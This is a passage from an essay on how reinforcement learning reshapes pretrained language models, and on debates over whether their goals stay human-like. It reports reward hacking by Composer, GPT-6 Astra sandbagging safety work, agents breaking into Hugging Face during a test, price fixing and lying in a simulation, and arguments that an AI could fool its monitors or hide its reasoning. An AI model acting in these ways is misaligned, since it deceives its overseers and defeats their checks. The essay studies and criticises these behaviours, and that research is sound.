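DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, though its name recalls AlphaGo Zero and people sometimes describe it as having learned to reason from nothing. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RL directly to this pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the middle step in which a model imitates worked solutions. The base model could already answer 15.6% of the questions in a 2024 American mathematics competition correctly, and RL raised that to 77.9%.

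The model starts with a success rate of 15.6%, far higher than random weights would give, and the training method depends on early successes. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is right, it scores about +3.9 and the others about -0.26 each, and training makes the tokens of the right answer more probable. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An answer with probability 0.01 appears in about 15% of groups of 16, and one with probability $10^{-6}$ appears in about one group in 60,000.

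Shen and colleagues conclude that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for reasoning in language models, and they say that RL on these models always starts from a pretrained network.

R1-Zero's training included a small penalty for departing from a reference model, but the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400-step run. As in the Diplomacy calculation, a moving reference slows the model's departure from its starting point but doesn't keep it nearby. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the penalty altogether, because a model that is learning to write long chains of thought may have to move far from where it started.

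RL may not move a model far, even without a penalty for changing its behaviour. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with training on example answers. When both methods had taught a model a new task equally well, RL had usually changed its behaviour less and damaged fewer of its old abilities, even without such a penalty. This is probably because RL learns from the model's own attempts. It can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's original behaviour.

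### Making up its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to self-play in *Absolute Zero*. One language model both invents programming problems and solves them. It might have to predict a short program's output from an input, or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program checks the answer. As a solver, the model earns reward for correct answers. As an inventor, it earns reward only for problems that it solves some but not all of the time. That reward is $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on the problem. The problems grow harder as the model improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent grew stronger.

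The researchers used no human-written problems for this stage and could start from a single program that returns its input. The resulting model did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of expert-selected problems. But the "zero" in the title refers only to the data in the RL stage. The model had already learned Python in pretraining, and versions that began with more training on code ended up stronger.

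In one run, a model built on Meta's Llama wrote in its chain of thought that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The researchers flagged this as a safety concern. The reward had nothing to do with outsmarting people, and the sentence reads like science fiction, so it most likely came from pretraining.

Cursor has built a similar supply of problems on a commercial scale. Once Composer 2.5 was solving most of its training tasks, Cursor began selecting and creating harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one type, a model deletes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Cursor found that Composer sometimes recovered the deleted code instead of rewriting it. It once worked out the format of a leftover cache file and found the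 missing function's signature there. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library.

Like the boat in the lagoon, Composer had found a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task. A resourceful programmer would recognise its methods. The reward reinforced the shortcut, but Composer's knowledge of caches and decompilers almost certainly came from text that people wrote.

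### Why tree search is hard to carry over

Tree search did more than anything else to turn AlphaGo Zero's rewards into skill, so a version for text might bring language models closer to that kind of training. Guo, Yang and colleagues tried one and reported that it failed. A search over tokens has far more branches than a search over Go moves. They limited how far each branch could expand, but then the model tended to settle for answers that were only locally good. They also found it hard to train an accurate enough network to judge unfinished answers, which the search needed.

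The last problem is probably the deepest. After 50 moves, a Go position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, and the game eventually ends with an exact result under the rules. After 5,000 tokens of an attempted proof, a model may be one step from the answer or following an approach that won't work, and it can still discard its work and start again. The value of the unfinished text depends more on what the model will do next than on anything in the text. Introducing his interview with Jang, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast says that RL without search has to determine which of more than 100,000 tokens produced the right answer.

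The difficulty largely disappears where software can check each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. After each step, Lean shows what remains to be proved, much as the rules of Go determine the position after each move. AlphaProof could therefore use a search in the style of AlphaZero. Its network still learned first from human data, starting with code and mathematical text and then moving to proofs that people had written in Lean.

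Other models learn to search within their own chain of thought. Shen and colleagues' chess models write out one line of play, return to an earlier position and write another. During RL, they searched more broadly but hardly any deeper, and they considered better moves. They still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves. Nobody programmed a rule for which line to extend, so their search is closer to the planning that the Sokoban agent learned than to AlphaZero's hand-written search. Unlike the Sokoban agent, though, the chess models learned how to lay out a search from examples before RL began.

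### Chains of thought that stop being English

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked that you can tell RL has worked properly when a model stops thinking in English. This could happen because the reward depends on the final answer, so the chain of thought doesn't have to make sense to a person. It only has to be usable by the model that writes it, so its conventions could drift, as they did among copies of one Diplomacy agent.

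R1-Zero showed some of this drift. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, mainly Chinese and English. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, and performance fell slightly. Mixing languages may therefore have helped somewhat, although both were human languages that the model had learned in pretraining.

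*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes chains of thought from o3 in which ordinary words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "overshadow" keep appearing where they make little sense to a human reader. The words may have acquired meanings specific to the model, or RL may have reinforced them only because they happened to occur in successful attempts. Readers can usually still follow the reasoning around them.

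Experiments with ciphers suggest why models haven't moved further from human language. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) used prompts and fine-tuning to make up to ten models reason about mathematics problems in each of 28 ciphers and other encodings. The models could reason well in rot13, a simple letter-shifting cipher that is common on the internet. In less familiar ciphers their accuracy could drop sharply, even when they could translate the same cipher into English. Accuracy tended to be higher for ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, and it improved only slowly with more fine-tuning examples.

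A model that switches to reasoning in an unfamiliar code will therefore earn less reward until it has had a lot of practice. StarCraft agents faced the same obstacle when they first tried to build aircraft. However, the cipher experiments imposed a complete code on the model, whereas drift under RL could happen one word at a time, with each change barely reducing reward.

A model may still think in readable English after RL has changed how it thinks. DeepSeek rewarded readable thinking directly, and other developers have sometimes let rewards depend on a model's thinking by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed its chain of thought to the process that judged its behaviour. This can reward a model for thoughts that look acceptable,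 so the wording may stay familiar but reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

### Strengthening old abilities or building new ones

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and after RL it solves the problem in 60%. If each model gets one attempt, RL greatly improves the chance of success. But the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt, so with 256 attempts the pretrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. In this example, RL has made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

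Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that, given enough attempts, pretrained models solved at least as many problems as their RL-trained versions. Other researchers, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that RL can combine two skills from pretraining into a new one, as it did for Hanna and Corrado's agent on the grid.

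In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) froze nearly all of a model's parameters and fine-tuned the rest. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from training every parameter. A hundred parameters can't store much of a skill, so most of it must already have been in the network.

Chess lets researchers see how RL changes the probability of each move. If RL only sharpened a model's existing preferences, the new probabilities would be proportional to a power of the old ones, $\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would go to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sharpening never changes the order of the moves. Shen and colleagues found that this formula described the average effect of RL but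 fitted many positions badly.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also did more harm on hard puzzles, where in many positions it strengthened the model's most probable wrong move while the right one stayed outside the top three. This helps explain why RL always improved the models' first attempts but did little to improve the larger models' chances of success within 16 attempts, and sometimes slightly reduced them.

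The promotion of rare moves is the best evidence in these experiments that RL does more than reinforce moves that were already likely. But "below 5%" includes moves that are not very rare. A move with probability 0.04 has about a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so RL has plenty of opportunities to reward it. AlphaGo Zero reached its best moves from weights that initially did not make those moves more likely than others, and it needed search to find them.

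As rare moves become common, though, even rarer moves become likely enough to be sampled. A long enough run could in principle repeat this process until the model played in ways that had almost no probability under the pretrained model. Most academic studies of language models have used shorter runs than the leading laboratories, so their results are weaker evidence about the models that have had the most RL.

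### The style of the AI proofs

Models trained with a great deal of RL produced the mathematical results of late 2026, and mathematicians can read those results. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

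The complaint about credit is good evidence that the model used familiar ideas, since the experts could identify whose they were. What the model added could still include unfamiliar steps. AlphaZero's chess also combined familiar ideas in new ways.

Mathematics may also be a poor place to look for non-human reasoning. The model has to prove a statement that people wrote, using definitions that people chose, and it can save a lot of work by starting from theorems people have already proved. Even a system trained without human data would have to work within the statement and its definitions, though it might prove very different intermediate theorems. A reward for correct proofs does not discourage a pretrained model from using human methods that work.

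### Motives after heavy RL

Evidence about what these models aim at is harder to interpret than evidence about how they solve problems. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra secretly did worse work on some tasks when they were framed as safety research. The gap grew during RL and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the Hugging Face platform during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

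Human text describes ethical doubt at length, so RL may have strengthened a disposition the model already had from pretraining. One would expect reward to produce an interest in scoring with or without human data. But students preparing for an exam also want to see the marking scheme, and a model could have learned that interest from text about them. To separate the effects of reward and pretraining, researchers would have to vary the pretraining text and keep the RL the same.

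## The argument from game systems to language models, premise by premise

No developer has yet varied a leading model's pretraining text to find out where its motives come from, so people argue by analogy with systems that have simpler training histories. Some argue that starting from human text keeps language models from becoming systems like AlphaZero, while others argue that language models are on the way to becoming such systems.

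### The reassuring argument

1. RL can build an agent from random weights, with nothing human in it.
2. Pretraining on human text gives a language model human-like agency, because the model learns to simulate people who pursue goals.
3. RL on a pretrained model reuses this agency, because reuse is easier than building another kind from scratch.
4. No foreseeable RL will change this.

If all four premises are true, a language model's goals will be human dispositions in new proportions. The argument draws on the persona selection model, an account by Marks and colleagues, who don't endorse all of the argument. They cite the AlphaZero family as proof that RL can build agency from scratch. They define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They also give reasons to expect reuse of human dispositions,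 but doubt that it will last.

The conclusion offers some reassurance that a model will be predictable, but not that it will be good. Human text includes many villains, and Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. Developers would at least recognise these traits, and could use human examples of them to learn what to look for inside the network.

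### Agency with nothing human in it

AlphaZero is weaker evidence than it seems that RL can build agency, because its designers wrote the search that compares outcomes and the rule that scores finished games. The Sokoban agent is better evidence because it learned to plan without a hand-written search or human solutions to copy.

The Sokoban agent shows that RL can build an agent inside a network. It doesn't show that the result would be strange or dangerous, since the Sokoban agent steers boxes towards targets, as any player would. It also doesn't show that RL would build a second agent inside a network that already had one.

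### Characters from the training text

Marks and colleagues cite several experiments that suggest the finished assistant relies on the same mechanisms that a pretrained model may use to simulate people who pursue goals. In one, researchers found a direction in the internal activity of chat models that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction was present before any assistant training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans.

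Other researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled this change also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Models did not become broadly malicious when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. This result is expected if training examples serve as evidence about who is writing, because a programmer who inserts a flaw on request isn't being malicious.

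Even a goal that sounds alien can come from human writing. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about AI takeover often feature a machine whose goal is to make them.

This evidence may overstate how often models reuse features from pretraining, because researchers may find those features easier to interpret than ones learned later. Much of the evidence also comes from short fine-tuning runs rather than heavy RL.

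### Whether reuse is easier

Marks and colleagues argue that simulating characters is a very flexible way to produce goal-directed behaviour, because a model that can simulate a great many people can produce a new agent by giving a character new goals and beliefs. Training after pretraining also takes place almost entirely in dialogues, where developers reward things that a knowledgeable, helpful person might plausibly say. Marks and colleagues compare the result to vertebrate forelimbs, which evolved from one set of bones rather than separately for each purpose.

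The comparison supports the claim that RL reuses existing machinery, but not the conclusion that the resulting goals will be humanlike. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper have the same basic bones as a human arm, but are used for flying and swimming. Similarly, RL could keep the machinery for simulating people while changing what the simulated character wants until that character resembled nobody in the training text. The more flexible the machinery is, the less its human origin limits the goals it can serve.

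The argument therefore also needs the premise that the character stays close to the ones in the text. This premise may not hold, because in the Diplomacy experiments an agent that started from human play drifted away from human conventions when nothing kept it near them. But Diplomacy self-play had no human partners to correct the drift, whereas developers reward language models partly for suiting human users.

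Reuse also seems incomplete. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to the trained assistant, though in one study these made up less than 1% of all features. Many relate to behaviour such as refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. The small share is only mildly reassuring, because a new mechanism for choosing between characters might need very few features.

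### Whether more RL would change this

Marks and colleagues doubt the fourth premise partly because of the scale of future RL, and partly because characters may not continue to fit every task easily. For example, no person in the training text perceives genomic data directly as a sense, or runs machinery in hundreds of factories at once. A model trained for such work might have less to reuse from that text. But each generation of models is also trained on text about the previous one, so the text will contain more examples of what an AI assistant is like, and later models may build on those.

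Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the effects of RL to become significant as it comes to use more computing power than pretraining. In the scenario, developers first succeed in giving a model a helpful, harmless and honest identity, but training on long tasks then distorts it. The model's concept of honesty loosens to permit convenient turns of phrase, and later to permit lies that help it finish a task. The model also starts to pursue things like information and resources for their own sake, because working out why it needs them each time takes effort. After much more training, its main drives are things like writing code that works and making good use of limited computing power.

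Kokotajlo doesn't think this requires a second agent. In his view, the same assistant persists throughout but stops resembling any character in the pretraining text. So he can accept that RL reuses human-like agency and still reject the conclusion that the assistant's goals will be human dispositions. His expectation about RL's share of computing power is less decisive, because that share doesn't measure how much RL changes a model's aims.

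A related dispute concerns models far more capable than anyone in their training text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and will behave later, and that basing the safety of superintelligence on it is risky. A reply objects that developers can shape a model's values in advance even if the text contains no well-behaved superintelligences. On this view, a model that turns on people once it has power had bad values all along, and power only revealed them. Even if that is true, a developer who had tested the model only while it was weak could have missed those values.

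### Human data as a temporary aid

The worrying argument starts from the order in which the game systems appeared. Jesse Hoogland, executive director of the research organisation Timaeus, lists three cases. AlphaGo learned from human games, and AlphaZero then surpassed it without them. Agents trained on human recordings of Minecraft did reasonably well, and DreamerV3 then found diamonds by learning on its own. Theorem-proving programs learned from human proofs, and AlphaProof then reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hoogland adds a fourth entry, a language model pretrained on human data, and leaves the reader to fill in the next step.

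Hoogland claims that developers often need imitation to get RL working but can usually discard it afterward. He regrets that safety researchers stopped treating AlphaZero as a guide to future systems. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) also compares pretraining on internet text followed by RL to AlphaGo's training, and proposes overhauling pretraining because AlphaZero overturned that approach in Go.

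The three cases support this to different degrees. In Go, a program trained without human games became stronger than one trained with them, though other differences between the programs may have contributed. DreamerV3 didn't copy people, but it had easier controls and an easier task than the agents trained on recordings. Its developers also told it which steps counted as progress by rewarding it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond.

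Like AlphaGo and unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started from human data. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. RL started from this network and greatly improved it. AlphaProof learned mostly from proofs and disproofs that it had found itself, so Hoogland is right that RL supplied much of its strength.

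AlphaProof also needed problems written by humans. A program can reach every position in normal chess from one starting position, so it can produce all its own practice by playing. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no such starting position. They used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. A mistranslation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

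Most of what people want from a language model can't be checked this quickly and exactly. If an AI had to run a company for a year to find out whether a business plan was good, it would need 4.9 million company-years to get as many results as AlphaGo Zero got in three days, and the rules of business would change before the trials were over. Simulation could speed this up, but then the AI would be learning what succeeds in the simulator. Programming and formal mathematics are closer to Go in this respect, so Hoogland's pattern is most likely to continue there.

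Even there, developers who could do without human text would have a strong reason to keep it if they wanted an assistant that people can talk to. A system trained from nothing might prove theorems better, but it wouldn't know English or what its users mean by a tidy program.

### Byrnes's either–or

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion without assuming that language models will follow AlphaZero. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he asks how any AI could found and run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would almost never achieve such things, and he thinks only two explanations of how an AI could find the right actions work in practice. The AI may imitate people who can already do it, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism.

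Byrnes thinks today's language models aren't ruthless because they imitate people, most of whom aren't ruthless. But he also thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond its human data, and so can't produce superintelligence. If language models continue to depend mainly on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and some other kind of AI will. If someone modifies them to go far beyond human data, the modification will have to draw on consequentialism. Either way, superintelligence will come from a method that makes an AI ruthless unless someone finds out how to prevent that. Byrnes expects it to come from a new kind of AI based on RL and planning, as he believes the brain is. His longer essay *Foom & Doom 2* attributes the competence of brains entirely to RL and that of language models largely to imitation.

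He uses "ruthless" to mean indifferent to anyone's welfare and willing to lie, cheat or steal whenever that is useful. He argues that search makes a system ruthless because it looks for the best way to satisfy an objective as written. For example, a system given the objective "it's good if the human is happy" would have a reason to drug the human, and one given "it's bad to lie" would treat it as "it's bad to get caught lying".

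His claim that language models get almost all their ability from imitation looks too strong, because o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o with the same pretraining. This hardly weakens his argument and only makes it more likely that superintelligence will come from modified language models rather than from something new.

Commenters on the essay doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only options. One pointed out that people learn a great deal from surprises, which is neither copying nor pursuing a goal. Byrnes replied that people learn what the world is like from surprises, while his two options concern how they choose what to do. In a new field with nobody to copy, an agent can't choose an action from accurate predictions alone. This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out mixtures, such as a system that searches for actions while copying people's sense of which outcomes are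 worth having.

### Does search make an agent ruthless?

Humans are the obvious counterexample, because they pursue outcomes well enough to have built civilisation and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this, and attributes most people's lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks there is probably a way to give an AI something similar, but that nobody knows it yet.

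Game systems can't settle the matter. They ignore whatever their reward doesn't measure, as the boat in the lagoon did when it rammed its rivals. But there is nobody in Go to be kind or cruel to. AlphaZero also started with no kindness, so its training doesn't show whether RL removes kindness that a system already has.

A search also does not always optimise for the reward its designers wrote. One commenter observed that a planning agent maximises its own learned estimate of how good an outcome is, and that this estimate might respond to learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The CoinRun agent shows that training can produce a stand-in for the reward. But the commenter warned that a powerful search can find plans that score highly on the agent's concept of prudence without being prudent, just as it can exploit errors in a reward.

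Byrnes has a more general argument that reward won't favour real honesty over pretended honesty. Suppose that cheating gains an AI 1 point if nobody notices and costs it 9 points if somebody does. With probability $p$ of detection, the average gain from cheating is

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 9 = 1 - 10p$$

Cheating gains half a point on average when the risk of detection is 5%, and loses a point on average when the risk is 20%. An honest AI never cheats, so it always scores 0. A ruthless AI that knows the risk cheats in the first case and behaves honestly in the second, so on average it never scores less than the honest AI and sometimes scores more.

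The argument depends on the ruthless AI knowing the risk of being caught. If the risk is 20% and it believes 5%, it repeatedly loses points that the honest AI keeps. A commenter made a similar case about humans. People read one another well and pretending takes effort, so someone who only pretended to care about friends would end up with fewer of them. Byrnes answered that pretending is emotionally draining for most people because they aren't ruthless, and that a superintelligence could easily work out what its overseers were looking for. Much depends on whether developers' ability to detect cheating improves as fast as the AI's ability to hide it. Byrnes is pessimistic even about tools for inspecting the network's internals, because training against what they detect may teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

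### A sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to test whether imitation could be enough. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new training data from outside. He asks whether they could make progress comparable to what humans made between 30,000 BC and today.

Byrnes thinks that present-day language models could not. If they kept their discoveries only as text to reread, they would have to understand whole new sciences that were not in their weights. If they also updated their weights, they would need a way to select which ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seemed right would let errors accumulate. Selecting ideas by whether they work would prevent this, but he argues that any such test amounts to an objective. Centuries of training on that objective would leave almost nothing of pretraining's influence,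 including the kindness that came from it.

His follow-up post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), develops the point about text with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on everything written before linear algebra existed, then given a linear algebra textbook to read. The book's concepts build on each other, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model's weights don't change as it reads, and each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so Byrnes expects it to run out of layers before it has worked its way up to eigenvectors. A human student would spend weeks on the book, and the earlier concepts would have become familiar by the time the student reached the later ones.

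A commenter replied that the model can write notes as it works. Each note feeds the result of one full pass back into the first layer of the next, so a long series of notes allows far more steps than a single pass. RL could also train the model to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook, which the model has to interpret from scratch each time. He acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

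Whether notes are enough matters for a model's goals, because a model that can keep learning from notes doesn't have to change the weights that hold its human dispositions. If notes aren't enough, the weights have to change, and what happens to the model's goals depends on what guides the changes.

One commenter proposed repeating, throughout the centuries in the box, the training that gives a model its good character. Byrnes replied that this training works only because the model still uses words roughly as people do. If people who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had always gone on to lie, training a model to say that it will be honest would teach it to lie. As the model's weights drift from pretraining, the character training becomes less effective.

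A toy calculation shows how much turns on this reply. Let $h$ be the share of a model's conduct that comes from human dispositions, and suppose that each round of learning removes a fraction $a$ of it. If character training restores a fixed fraction $c$ of what is missing, the change per round is

$$\Delta h = -a h + c(1-h)$$

and $h$ settles at $c/(a+c)$. With $a$ at 1% and $c$ at 2%, that is two-thirds. Even if learning removes 3% per round, $h$ settles at 40%. If Byrnes is right, however, character training becomes weaker as $h$ falls. Replacing $c$ with $ch$ gives

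$$\Delta h = h\,[\,c(1-h) - a\,]$$

and now $h$ settles at $1 - a/c$ if $c$ is larger than $a$, and otherwise falls to zero. It settles at one-half when learning removes 1% per round, and disappears completely when learning removes 3%. Repeated character training can therefore work even on Byrnes's assumption, but only if it is strong enough compared with everything else the model is learning.

Developers could instead have a separate model with fixed weights judge the learning model's character. Byrnes expects the learning model to learn to fool the judge if the training is powerful, and to keep drifting if the training is weak.

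The box is a good test of whether human dispositions would survive indefinitely without people, but it doesn't represent the next few years well, because developers will keep adding new human text, testing their models and replacing them. Selecting ideas also need not favor ruthlessness. Lean rejects a false theorem whatever motive produced it, and a model trained only on Lean's results gains nothing by deceiving anyone. But Lean can't be used to judge which theorems are worth proving, and a society of models that had to choose its own projects for centuries would need some standard for that.

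Byrnes also says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by RL alone, from random weights, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's chain of thought became unrecognisable in any language and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if RL produced a non-ruthless model that could do things that had a probability of about $10^{-100}$ under the pretrained model. The chess moves that RL made common in small language models were far more probable than that before RL.

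### Strange strategies and strange goals

Both arguments often rely on inferring a system's goals from its methods. AlphaGo's move 37 was strange, but it served the ordinary goal of winning. The CoinRun agent ran and jumped much as a human player would, but not to get the coin. Similarly, a language model may reason in unreadable symbols while only trying to finish the user's program, or reason in fluent English while pursuing a goal the user would never guess.

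Marks and colleagues give an example of how hard this can be to detect. Suppose a pretrained model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole still withholds information it contains. A user would see the same answer in either case.

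When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits in a simulated business, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The reason is similarly unclear, because these familiar human strategies would fit either a character modelled on an unscrupulous executive or a search for profit that used whatever worked.

To tell which goal a system has learned, researchers need situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour, as they did when they moved the coin in the game. Marks and colleagues tried something similar by looking at what Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes when it isn't speaking as the assistant. They gave it an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin and would ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it landed heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model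 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave heads and tails about the same probability. Later training had evidently spread the assistant's preferences to text the model writes outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant character's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired the preferences. They don't think the result favours either explanation by much.
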